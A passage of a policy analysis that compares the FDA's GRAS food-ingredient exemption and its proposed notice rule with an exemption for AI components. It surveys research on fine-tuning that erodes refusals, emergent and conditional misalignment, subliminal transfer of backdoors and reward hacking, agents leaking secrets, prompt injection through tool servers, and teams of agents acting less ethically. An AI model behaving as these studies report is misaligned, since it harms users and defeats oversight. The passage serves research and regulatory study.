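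To qualify for the exemption at present, a substance must make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet. The FDA would extend the exemption to substances that companies add to food directly, and would replace the limit with 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The two limits are the same for an average adult. Half a part per billion is 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of food and drink, so someone who consumes 3 kilograms a day would take in 1.5 micrograms, about one-fortieth of the weight of a grain of table salt. The proposed limit allows the same amount for a person who weighs 60 kilograms.

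The limits differ for small children, who eat more for their size. A 12-kilogram toddler who consumes 1.2 kilograms of food and drink a day could take in 0.6 micrograms under the old limit but only 0.3 under the new one. According to Eurofins' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification*, the FDA intends the change to protect different age groups more consistently. The proposal would make the limit stricter for some people while applying the exemption to many more substances.

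Ronholm and Hansen reply that some chemicals are harmful well below 0.5 parts per billion. They cite PFOA and PFOS, industrial compounds that stay in the human body for years, so tiny daily doses can build up. They also point out that the exemption ignores combinations. Twenty substances that each just met the limit and affected the same organ would give an adult a total of 30 micrograms a day.

These are good objections to a threshold based on typical chemicals, though a rule could answer the one about PFOA by also excluding substances that accumulate in the body. The further claim that the FDA would be virtually unable to identify the exempted substances seems overstated, because a company has to ask the agency for this exemption. The exemption is safer than self-affirmation in that respect, since the FDA rather than the seller decides whether the exposure is low enough. Exposure is also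 easier to check than whether experts agree.

### Notice without review

Consumer groups mainly object that a notice is not a safety review. Ronholm and Hansen say the proposal describes the failures of voluntary notice persuasively but does little to correct them, and they want the FDA to evaluate all new additives before sale. CSPI objects that companies may declare a chemical safe even if it is new, little studied and not widely accepted. Mandatory notice would make these decisions public, but companies would still make them.

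Ronholm and Hansen also criticize a provision that would let companies withhold unpublished safety data. The provision matters less than they suggest for a full notice, because a company could keep only its corroborating studies private. Their criticism is stronger for the streamlined route, where at first nobody outside the company, including the FDA, would see any evidence.

The Natural Products Association, a trade group, worries that mandatory notice would work much like approval (Masterson, 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*). This could happen if food manufacturers refused to buy an ingredient until the FDA had sent a letter saying it had no questions. A supplier might then wait more than a year for its first customer, even though the law would let it sell immediately.

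A company with a sound safety file can also reasonably question the benefit of sending it to the FDA, since the legal standard would not change. The FDA estimates that the rule would cost a total of about $10.5 million a year, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million. That is very little for the food industry as a whole, but the agency expects an affected small firm to pay between $7,800 and $53,100, or more than 3 percent of its annual revenue. These figures exclude the cost of any new studies that companies might need.

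US agencies generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the rule would roughly cover its cost if it prevented one death a year, though nobody knows whether it would.

Even if companies had to file notices, the FDA might not read them. In the 2021 case, a coalition of ingredient companies warned that a mandatory system would overwhelm the agency with countless ingredients. Ronholm and Hansen, who disagree with industry on most other points, cite press reports that agency staff fear the same thing. Gibson Dunn's lawyers note that the FDA has not estimated how many more people it would need. Investigators could still search unread notices after an outbreak, but the notices would not prevent the first illnesses.

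FDA officials defended the proposal in much the same terms at a public webinar on October 15. They said it would give the agency and the public a clearer picture of the food supply while preserving the exemption from premarket approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

### Can the FDA require notice?

The main obstacle to requiring GRAS notices is the FDA's own statement in its 2016 rule that "we lack express statutory authority to require companies to submit GRAS notices". The agency added that it might be able to require them without express authority. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* describes the new proposal as resting on implied authority.

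The implied authority comes from section 701(a) of the food law, which lets the FDA issue regulations for the law's "efficient enforcement". The law prohibits unapproved additives, which include any substance that a company has wrongly declared GRAS. The FDA can hardly enforce this prohibition if companies that make this mistake never report their conclusions. On this view, a notice gives the agency information it needs to do a job Congress has already given it.

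Opponents can answer that Congress set up a detailed procedure for additives in section 409 and deliberately left GRAS substances out of it. They can argue that requiring a company to submit a full safety file for an exempt substance takes back part of the exemption. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* raises this possible conflict with the 1958 amendment, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a significant legal challenge. Venable (2025) had questioned the FDA's authority nearly a year before the agency published the proposed rule. Ronholm and Hansen disagree, citing a legal analysis that concludes the FDA could go further and require review before sale.

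The Supreme Court made the question harder for the FDA in 2024, when it overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new, but the FDA's consistent view was that notice is voluntary. In 2021, the FDA won because the statute was silent and the agency's reading was reasonable. If a company sues over the new rule, the judge will no longer have to defer to the FDA on those grounds.

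The proposal's modest terms make more sense in this light. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said it would close an information gap while "respecting the limitation to our authority". A rule limited to gathering information is easier to defend under section 701(a) than one that keeps products off the market. Penalizing companies that don't submit information, or banning sales during review, would look more like the approval from which Congress exempted these substances. The features that consumer groups dislike most may therefore give the rule its best chance in court.

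### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress could end the dispute over authority with one sentence of legislation. The health department has urged it to legislate, and Diamantas has described discussions between the parties. But according to Gibson Dunn, no GRAS bill before Congress in August 2026 had sponsors from both parties. Likely points of disagreement include which conclusions companies would have to report, what the FDA could do to companies that didn't report them, and whether taxes or industry fees would fund the work.

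One of the more ambitious bills is the Ensuring Safe and Toxic-Free Foods Act, sponsored by Senator Edward Markey. As introduced, it would require the FDA to rewrite its rule so that companies must submit their evidence, the public can comment on it, and people with conflicts of interest cannot serve as the experts. This would change who judges an ingredient, which the FDA's proposal would not do. The bill would also give the agency express authority it now lacks.

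States can act without waiting for Congress. New York's Food Safety and Chemical Disclosure Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a company that relied on its own GRAS conclusion without notifying the FDA to send its evidence to the state, which would publish it. The bill would not require state approval, but it would make more information public than the FDA's streamlined route, which would list ingredients without the reasons for thinking them safe. The law would bind only companies that sell in New York, but toxicologists anywhere could read the filings.

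Federal food law does not generally prevent states from making their own rules about ingredients. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a growing patchwork of conflicting state requirements that complicates national production, and notes that the FDA could not have overridden them in its proposal. Only Congress can do that. Food companies might therefore accept mandatory notice in return for a federal law that sets uniform national rules. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) reports, however, that state lawmakers and Kennedy's supporters oppose overriding the states, and that Consumer Reports also wants states to remain free to act.

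### Why the exemption has been hard to repair

In 1958, Congress could have required companies to send the FDA a brief notice at almost no cost, because few companies yet had safety conclusions of their own to report. Without that requirement, the exemption became harder to change as companies came to rely on it. Their undisclosed ingredients are now in so many products that the FDA does not propose to ask for the evidence behind all of them. The lack of notice also makes a notice requirement harder to justify, because the FDA must estimate the benefit of imposing a cost on industry, and it cannot estimate the harm from substances it doesn't know about.

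Congress's inaction, which defenders of the exemption may cite, is weak evidence that the system works tolerably well, because harm from undisclosed ingredients is so hard to trace. Congress can also change such a system. Broderick supported his ruling by citing the FDA's similar voluntary scheme for cosmetics, and the next year Congress made companies register their cosmetics factories and list their products.

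In 2010, GAO encouraged the FDA to ask Congress for the authority to require notice if it needed it. Sixteen years later, the agency is trying to require notice by rule, without new authority from Congress. Even if it published a final rule the day after comments close, and no court stopped it, companies would not have to comply until August 2028, almost seventy years after Congress created the exemption. A legislature that exempted AI components without requiring notice could face the same difficulty much sooner, because developers release new components far faster than food companies introduce new ingredients.

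## Experiments on whether AI components keep a system safe

The component exemption depends on two assumptions: that a base model that has passed review stays safe after fine-tuning, and that components that are safe separately stay safe when an agent uses them together. Researchers can test both by comparing the same system with and without the component, which is much easier than measuring an ingredient's effects on people over thirty years. The failures they have found since 2023 are less universal than the first reports suggested, but they are hard to predict from one component to the next.

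### Harmless training data

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that later training can unintentionally undo some of this work. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had a stronger model, GPT-4, grade how harmful the answers were.

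After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Training on Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. Mixing examples of refusals into Alpaca only partly offset the rise. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21.8 percent with 250 examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000, still about four times the original rate.

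Both models are now obsolete, but later models have shown the same effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested two versions of Llama 3 that initially complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, one version complied with 85.7 percent of the requests and the other with 59.6 percent. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, showed the same trend. The models lost much less of their other skills, such as answering science questions. In the shoe-shop example, a firm could therefore miss the damage if it checked only whether its model answered questions about returns correctly.

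The choice of harmless examples also affects safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks training examples by how far they shift a model's internal activity toward compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked left models safer than the originals on several tests. Developers' published models seem to vary in the same way. *SafeTune* (2026) cites an audit in which results differed between safety tests, even within a single model family.

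This variation is a bigger problem for the exemption than a uniform loss would be. If every fine-tune removed a tenth of a model's refusals, experts could allow for that and agree on which uses were still safe. But when one harmless dataset weakens a model and another strengthens it, a published study of one firm's model is poor evidence about another firm's. A firm can test its own model, probably in a day or two, but it would then be relying on its own new result instead of on something experts already recognized.

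### Emergent misalignment

A model that refuses less often is dangerous mainly when a user asks for something harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger failure, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming questions with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of those answers advocated eradicating humanity. A control model trained on secure code did not give such answers.

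The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20 percent misaligned answers, came from eight questions the original team selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, 6 percent of answers were misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 downloadable open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two copies completed 240 unfinished sentences. This comparison separates the effect of the insecure code from any damage that fine-tuning itself might do. For a sentence about betrayal by a trusted person, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening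 the person with a gun.

GPT-4o again became misaligned, and its score for deception worsened by 23 percentage points. But only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models, by Craig Dickson, in which well under 1 percent of answers were misaligned.

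Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a broader comparison in November. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets of bad answers, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, using questions from outside the subject of the training data. Their score expresses each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

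change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model was deceptive in 20 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 40 percent afterwards, the score would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A model that always misbehaved afterwards would score 1.

The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose rate of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. Both scores are somewhat uncertain. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ordinary ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the researchers suspect that their training method left much of it unchanged. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's experience suggests that a second run can turn out differently.

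The controls in this study are the best evidence so far in favor of exempting some fine-tuned models. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models scored close to zero. This seems to conflict with the results for Alpaca, where good answers did serious damage. One likely reason is that Domingues and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, whereas the 100-example experiment adjusted all of Llama 3. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. If the more limited training explains the difference, the exemption could require it, much as the FDA limits the level of an ingredient.

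Experts cannot yet reliably say which base models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their most vulnerable model had 14 billion parameters. Minor features of the data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length. After they equalized the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between misalignment and good behavior.

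The shoe-shop firm might accidentally train its model on bad answers. In some of the 20,000 past conversations, employees probably invented a reason to deny a refund or promised a delivery date they knew was wrong. If 5 percent of the conversations include such an answer, the model would learn from 1,000 deceptive answers. No experiment has used this dataset, and training on petty dishonesty about shoes may well do less harm than training on insecure code. But the firm would be wrong to assume that its data are harmless just because they are about shoes.

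### Remedies and what they leave behind

Several precautions reduce the risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of task performance. They could not inspect GPT-4o partway through training, but a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed about three quarters of its misalignment and preserved almost all of its performance.

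*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five precautions that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. The best overall was to mix in general training examples that an aligned model and a misaligned one predict most differently. A company that hosts a base model could do this for every customer, so customers would not need to know how.

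Some remedies hide misalignment from the usual tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that presents the bad behavior as acceptable. All three could eliminate or greatly reduce misaligned answers to standard questions, but misalignment returned when the questions resembled the training data.

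In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but when the researchers changed a question about boredom on a road trip to mention a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation in various proportions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. When instructions made the questions look like programming tasks, the rate was 22.3 percent with only a fifth of the data insecure. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards did not remove the problem completely either.

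The remedies often reduced misalignment even when the cues were present, but these results still matter a great deal for how the shoe-shop firm should test its model. The firm's training data are about orders and returns, and its customers will write about the same things every day, supplying the cues without trying. A clean result on a general safety test would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe with customers. The firm would need to embed safety questions in realistic customer conversations, which it is well placed to do because it knows better than a regulator how the model will be used. But a firm that wanted to pass could leave those questions out.

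Most of this research concerns models older or smaller than today's frontier models. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest frontier model that outsiders could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The experiments therefore can't show how fine-tuning would affect the newest closed models. But small firms mostly have the same access as researchers, so the tests cover many of the base models that a firm like this one could use.

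### Traits in innocuous data

Even if the firm reads through its training data and removes anything objectionable, it may not avoid trouble. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that have no visible connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, when they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names the cat far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

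Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than Cloud's team had, but they found it fragile. It was strongest with LoRA add-ons of a certain size, which varied by animal, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It did not appear in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. After one version of the training, a student based on Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers, up from 8.9 percent before it. When the researchers tested the same student without the system prompt used in training, the figure was 12.9 percent.

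This fragility protects the shoe-shop firm less than it might seem to, because the conditions that favor the effect are common. LoRA is popular with small firms because it is cheap, and a firm would normally use the same system prompt to train the model and to run it.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits more serious than a harmless fondness for wolves can also pass this way. Students trained only on numbers picked up part of their teacher's skill at counting letters, raising their accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. In a test with games, students trained on numbers tried to win by hacking in 58.3 percent of episodes. The researchers also transferred backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only under a particular condition.

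A model can pass traits to another model through ordinary prose as well as through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a small OpenAI model with an assigned preference paraphrased text unrelated to that preference, and a second copy of the model was trained on the paraphrases. Despite several layers of filtering, two of the five preferences transferred strongly and two weakly. The fifth did not transfer. The study did not test traits that affect safety.

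People wrote the shoe shop's conversations, so they carry no hidden signal from a teacher model. They could carry one if the firm had an AI model rewrite them, perhaps to remove customers' names and addresses before publishing the data. This is an obvious way to meet the exemption's requirement for public evidence, and a careful reader might find nothing wrong with the rewritten conversations. The firm could reduce the risk by using a well-tested model and recording which one it used. The research on fine-tuning doesn't apply to the calendar plugin, which contains no trained model, unless its developer also adapts the assistant.

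### Forty components

The experiments so far concern one change to one model, but an agent may use dozens of components at once. Suppose it uses 40, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a fault that its maker did not detect. That error rate would be impressive for a maker, but the chance of at least one fault in the system would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. If review cut the chance for each component to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one fault would fall to about 4 percent.

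In practice the faults would not be independent. If many of the components were fine-tuned from the same base model, they might share a weakness. The chance of at least one fault would then be lower than 33 percent, but the discovery of that weakness could expose a dozen components at once.

The calculation also omits faults caused by interactions between components. Forty components make 780 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1 percent chance of interacting harmfully, the chance of some fault in the system would rise from 33 to 69 percent. The owner could reduce this to 38 percent by dividing the components into eight isolated groups of five, with nothing able to pass between groups, because only 80 pairs could then interact. A fault in one group could also damage fewer components.

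### Safe separately, unsafe together

The figure of 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the measured rates are higher in some settings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools as they work. One of their examples involves two harmless updates. The first adds an employee, Bob, to a group allowed to see the company's bank accounts, while the list of accounts contains nothing sensitive. The second adds a real account to the list. Bob can then see that account, although neither update alone would have given him access.

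The researchers ran each task four times: once with no update, once with each update alone, and once with both. They kept only pairs of updates for which the first three runs were safe and useful, so that an update that was already bad by itself could not explain a failure in the fourth. Nobody tried to attack the agent. The researchers did the same for groups of three updates, keeping only groups in which every smaller combination was safe.

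| Test set | Pairs that failed together | Groups of three that failed together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The lowest rates come from the broadest set of tasks and are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the rates from the banking tasks, which concentrated on updates likely to affect each other. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, which is well behind the current frontier. A more capable model might notice that Bob should not see the account, or it might be better at finding the way in. Failures that take three updates together are rarer, but a regulator could test every pair and still miss them.

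Testing every combination would soon become impractical. With ten versions each of an agent's memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three of these categories, and one new tool adds another 120. The maker of that tool would have to test it again whenever someone else changed the memory or the instructions.

Information can also leak when every tool works as its maker promised. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) connected five models to eight trusted tools, including a web browser, a database and a file system, and gave them routine office tasks. They planted fake passwords and access keys where the models would come across them, then searched for exact copies wherever the models wrote their results. Some tasks, such as copying a whole folder, required copying the secrets, so the researchers counted a violation only when the model could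 have left them out, for example when writing a summary.

Depending on the model, agents spread secrets against policy in 11.5 to 41.3 percent of these tasks. The rate varied even more with the route the information took. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from zero to 74.4 percent, depending on where the information came from and where it went. An assistant that uses the calendar plugin to read appointments and send invitations might likewise copy a private note or a meeting password into an invitation, even without a malicious message from a stranger. The plugin's developer could test for such leaks by running the plugin alongside tools that users commonly install, but could not anticipate every tool.

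In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied combinations on a larger scale, examining all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 published add-ons for coding agents. Each add-on had passed an automatic check on its own. They flagged a pair if the two add-ons together had a risky set of abilities, such as reading private files and sending data to the internet. This flagged 22 percent of the pairs, but when a human auditor examined a sample of the flagged risks, only about 18 percent were real. That implies that very roughly 4 percent of all pairs are risky. The auditor judged what a pair could do, which an agent might never do in practice.

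The same researchers then directly asked several models to download and run an unknown program. With the same add-ons installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to do so in all nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. In a control, six other models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no add-ons, 11 of 18 with the risky pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The base model's willingness mattered more than the combination of add-ons. This supports the argument for concentrating review on base models, and it also shows why an exemption for the code-running tool could not apply to every base model, because the tool would be much safer with Sonnet than with Haiku.

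Malicious components are a separate danger. Li and colleagues list several benchmarks that connect agents to hostile tools, including MSB (12 types of attack) and MCPSecBench (17). In a small test by Wang and colleagues, hidden instructions produced no forbidden actions in 27 trials, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. A regulator could not rely on self-certification to keep out a maker who intends harm, so the fair comparison is between review and exemption for honest makers.

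Combining whole models creates further problems. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that testing models one at a time can miss harmful uses that become possible when someone divides a task among several. Cooperation can also lower standards when nobody intends misuse. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI developer Anthropic, compared single agents with teams of agents built from the same model. The 12 tasks set profit against ethics. In one, the agents had to propose ways for a company to sell more painkillers.

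With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved more of the business goals than single agents but scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, but it was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams lower. The researchers chose tasks with a built-in conflict, so the figures are not typical of office work. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that agents in a team tend to keep to their assigned job even when they observe harm they would have addressed alone. If the shoe shop replaced its employee with a refund agent, for example, each model might leave it to the other to notice that a customer was being cheated.

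### What the proofs establish

Two mathematical papers go further and argue that testing components separately could never guarantee a safe system. The proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) needs only three abilities, such as reading private files, sending messages, and leaking the files, which becomes possible when two agents combine the first two. Improving either agent's design would not change this.

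*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a similar argument about lists of approved agents. Suppose there are two locks, and the key to each is split between two agents. A1 and B1 hold the halves of the first key, and A2 and B2 hold the halves of the second. A regulator wants a list such that any two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. A1 and B2 hold halves that do not match, so they are safe together and both must be on the list. The same is true of A2 and B1. The list therefore includes all four agents, even though A1 and B1 together can open the first lock.

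The proof is sound, but it shows only that no list can be exactly right. A cautious regulator could leave both B agents off the list, which would prevent every dangerous pair but also forbid some harmless ones. Engineers routinely accept such trade-offs. The proofs do refute a general claim that a component is safe with anything. The exemption avoids that claim by requiring a stated use, but the description of that use would also have to list the other components, or at least specify which abilities must be absent.

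### Isolation and narrow tools

The results so far support the exemption best where the maker or owner can limit what a component does and what it can affect. Methods for doing this vary in reliability. Li and colleagues added instructions about handling secrets to the agent's prompt. The best version cut violations to 0.3 percent while the agent still completed about 80 percent of its tasks. However, general reminders had little effect, and results varied between models. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks an action only when it brings together components that might interact. At most 1.27 percent of the combinations they tested still failed, and the monitor checked only a fifth to a third of the agent's actions.

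Even low failure rates may be too high for medical records or bank details. For such data, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues for fixed rules that block a forbidden flow of data every time instead of making it less likely. An ordinary program can enforce such a rule whatever the base model outputs. Engineers can test that program thoroughly, or prove mathematically that it never breaks the rule. No comparable proof exists for the outputs of a large language model.

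The display-only calendar plugin is a good candidate for this treatment. It only needs permission to read appointments, and a proof could establish that no input makes it change or send anything. That would be stronger evidence than there is for most food ingredients, and experts could check it without trusting the developer. The proof would not cover the assistant, which would still be open to prompt injection. The stated use would therefore have to exclude running the plugin alongside tools that send information out, or require the assistant's maker to block information from passing between the plugin and those tools.

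Isolation helps less with the shoe shop's model, because that model already produces only text. If fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, the harm is in the text itself, so restricting the model's actions wouldn't prevent it, though a separate filter on its answers might.

The sandbox is the main safeguard for the code-running tool. Nobody can list in advance every program an agent might write, but engineers can test whether any program can escape the sandbox. If none can, they need to know much less about the agent. The spreadsheet use could then qualify on evidence about the sandbox alone, provided that the user cannot switch it off.

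## Measurements of AI components already in use

Developers already decide for themselves whether to release most AI components. The component exemption would be stricter in one respect, because a maker would have to conclude that experts agree the component is safe. Self-certification would start with components like today's, though makers might take more care under a legal standard.

AI components are easier to count than food ingredients. The FDA has only a rough estimate of how many substances companies never reported. Researchers, however, can download a public catalog of AI components and scan nearly everything in it. They have scanned catalogs of fine-tuned models, tool servers and agent skills, but not the components that companies keep private.

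### Fine-tuned models

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models, including 1,145,805 added in 2025. If one examiner needed a week for each, reviewing that year's additions would take about 23,000 examiners a year. Compared with the 50,000 components assumed earlier, these figures give much stronger support to the argument that there are too many components to review. But only 97,940 of the models, about 3 percent, had more than 100 downloads, and 2,000 examiners could review those in a year. The totals include base models and compressed copies as well as fine-tuned models.

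Developers describe a model on a page called a model card. Erfan and colleagues ran an automatic tool on the 97,940 more popular models and found information about safety risks for 9.8 percent and about technical limitations for 16.7 percent. These figures are probably too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, while *Learning From the Best* (2026), which examined 18 popular cards by hand, found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. Popular cards are also longer than most. In a broader sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture and test scores, but that safety-critical information was often missing.

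Documentation is no better for fine-tuned models. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 models and add-ons that developers had derived from four small base models. A keyword filter and a small AI judge found mentions of safety aims or measures on the model cards of only 147, or 5.5 percent. For a larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B, they found mentions for 324 of 3,353, or 9.7 percent. Some of these mentions are a cause for concern, because the counts include notes that the developer had removed the model's refusals.

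None of these studies directly counted how often a fine-tuned model's card repeats the safety claims of its base model. Cards for derived models often build on the base model's card, according to *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), but the low figures above suggest that most makers leave the safety claims out. Repeating them could be worse than omitting them, since fine-tuning may have made them false. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card that would identify the base model, its version and its safety training.

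Han and Takahashi also tested whether some published models had become less safe. They gave each model harmful requests from five public test sets and compared its score with that of the safety-trained version of the same base model. The table shows the results for seven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on a scale where 100 is best.

| Purpose of fine-tuning | Does the card mention safety? | Change in safety score |
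|---|---|---|
| Conversation, using content-safety data | Yes | −14.2 |
| Calling software functions, second version | No | −5.7 |
| Writing code | No | −3.1 |
| Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 |
| Removing refusals | Yes | −1.9 |
| Calling software functions, first version | Yes | −1.1 |
| Following general instructions | No | +6.2 |

The average loss was 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi give 4.9, but they include the original Llama model before its safety training. The four models whose cards mention safety lost 4.8 points on average, and the other three lost 0.8. Seven hand-picked models can't establish a pattern, but a regulator would be unwise to accept a model card's mention of safety as evidence that the model is safe. The researchers also instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests, which may be why the one without refusals lost so little. Four fine-tuned versions of a small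 Qwen model showed no average loss.

Some developers deliberately remove safeguards from models and advertise them as "uncensored." *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or at most 1.7 percent. Hugging Face had put a content warning on about one in six of them. A later search, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 re-uploaded compressed copies. An AI classifier rejected about 30 percent of the candidates as false matches, and it may have made mistakes. Because there were more than two copies for every original, Hugging Face could remove a model and still be distributing copies of it.

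### Tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools. A program that provides these tools is called an MCP server, and the calendar plugin would probably be one.

The most careful count is in *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which used a copy of the entire official MCP registry downloaded in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, 14,353 of which had source code available. An automatic scanner searched that code for 31 patterns associated with security faults and flagged at least one serious fault in 11.1 percent of the servers. Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand and found that only 56 percent were real, with accuracy ranging from 93 percent for one type of fault to 17 percent for another. Correcting for false alarms of each type lowered the share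 of servers with a serious fault to about 7.6 percent. Most of these servers were open to anyone who could reach them over a network, which looks more like carelessness than malice.

Kraishan's scanner found no server with hidden instructions meant to mislead an AI model. An earlier study of 1,899 servers, cited in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), found this kind of problem in 5.5 percent of them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025 and found 18 with suspicious descriptions and 833 with exploitable faults in their code. The studies covered different sets of servers and used different detectors, and Kraishan's would miss disguised instructions. An official could therefore defend almost any estimate of how common the problem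 is, from zero to about one in twenty.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of reading their code. An audit of 414 servers on the public internet found 68 faults serious enough to report, and 91.8 percent of the servers did not use OAuth, a standard login system. Some may not need it, for example if they only provide public data. Between two measurements three days apart, 41.6 percent of the confirmed servers disappeared.

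Servers that stay online often change. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6 percent had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since even a reworded description counts. But 370 servers, or 4.2 percent, began sending users' requests to a different internet host, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed a server when this happens. The registry keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves.

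This is a serious difficulty for the exemption, which would apply only to a stated version of a component. If the calendar plugin's developer concluded on Monday that the display-only version was safe, and on Tuesday added the ability to send invitations, users would need a way to find out that Monday's conclusion no longer applied, comparable to the new label a food company has to print when it changes a recipe.

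### Agent skills

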